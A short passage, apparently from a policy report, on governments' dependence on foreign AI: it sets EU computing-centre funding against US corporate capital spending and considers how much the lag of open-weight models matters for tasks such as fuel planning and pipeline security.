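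Governments may also say they are managing their dependence without doing much about it. Stanford FSI's memo finds that many national projects lack clear funding and technical expertise. In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven large AI computing centres, with a target of about 30 billion euros in combined public and private funding. Brookings compares this with the more than 700 billion dollars that five American companies were expected to spend that year on capital projects, including infrastructure.

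How much the lag matters depends on what the executor does. A fuel agency can probably manage with a planner that is four months out of date. A team protecting the country's pipelines from attackers who use the newest models may not be able to, and open-weight models in that field lag by six or seven months.
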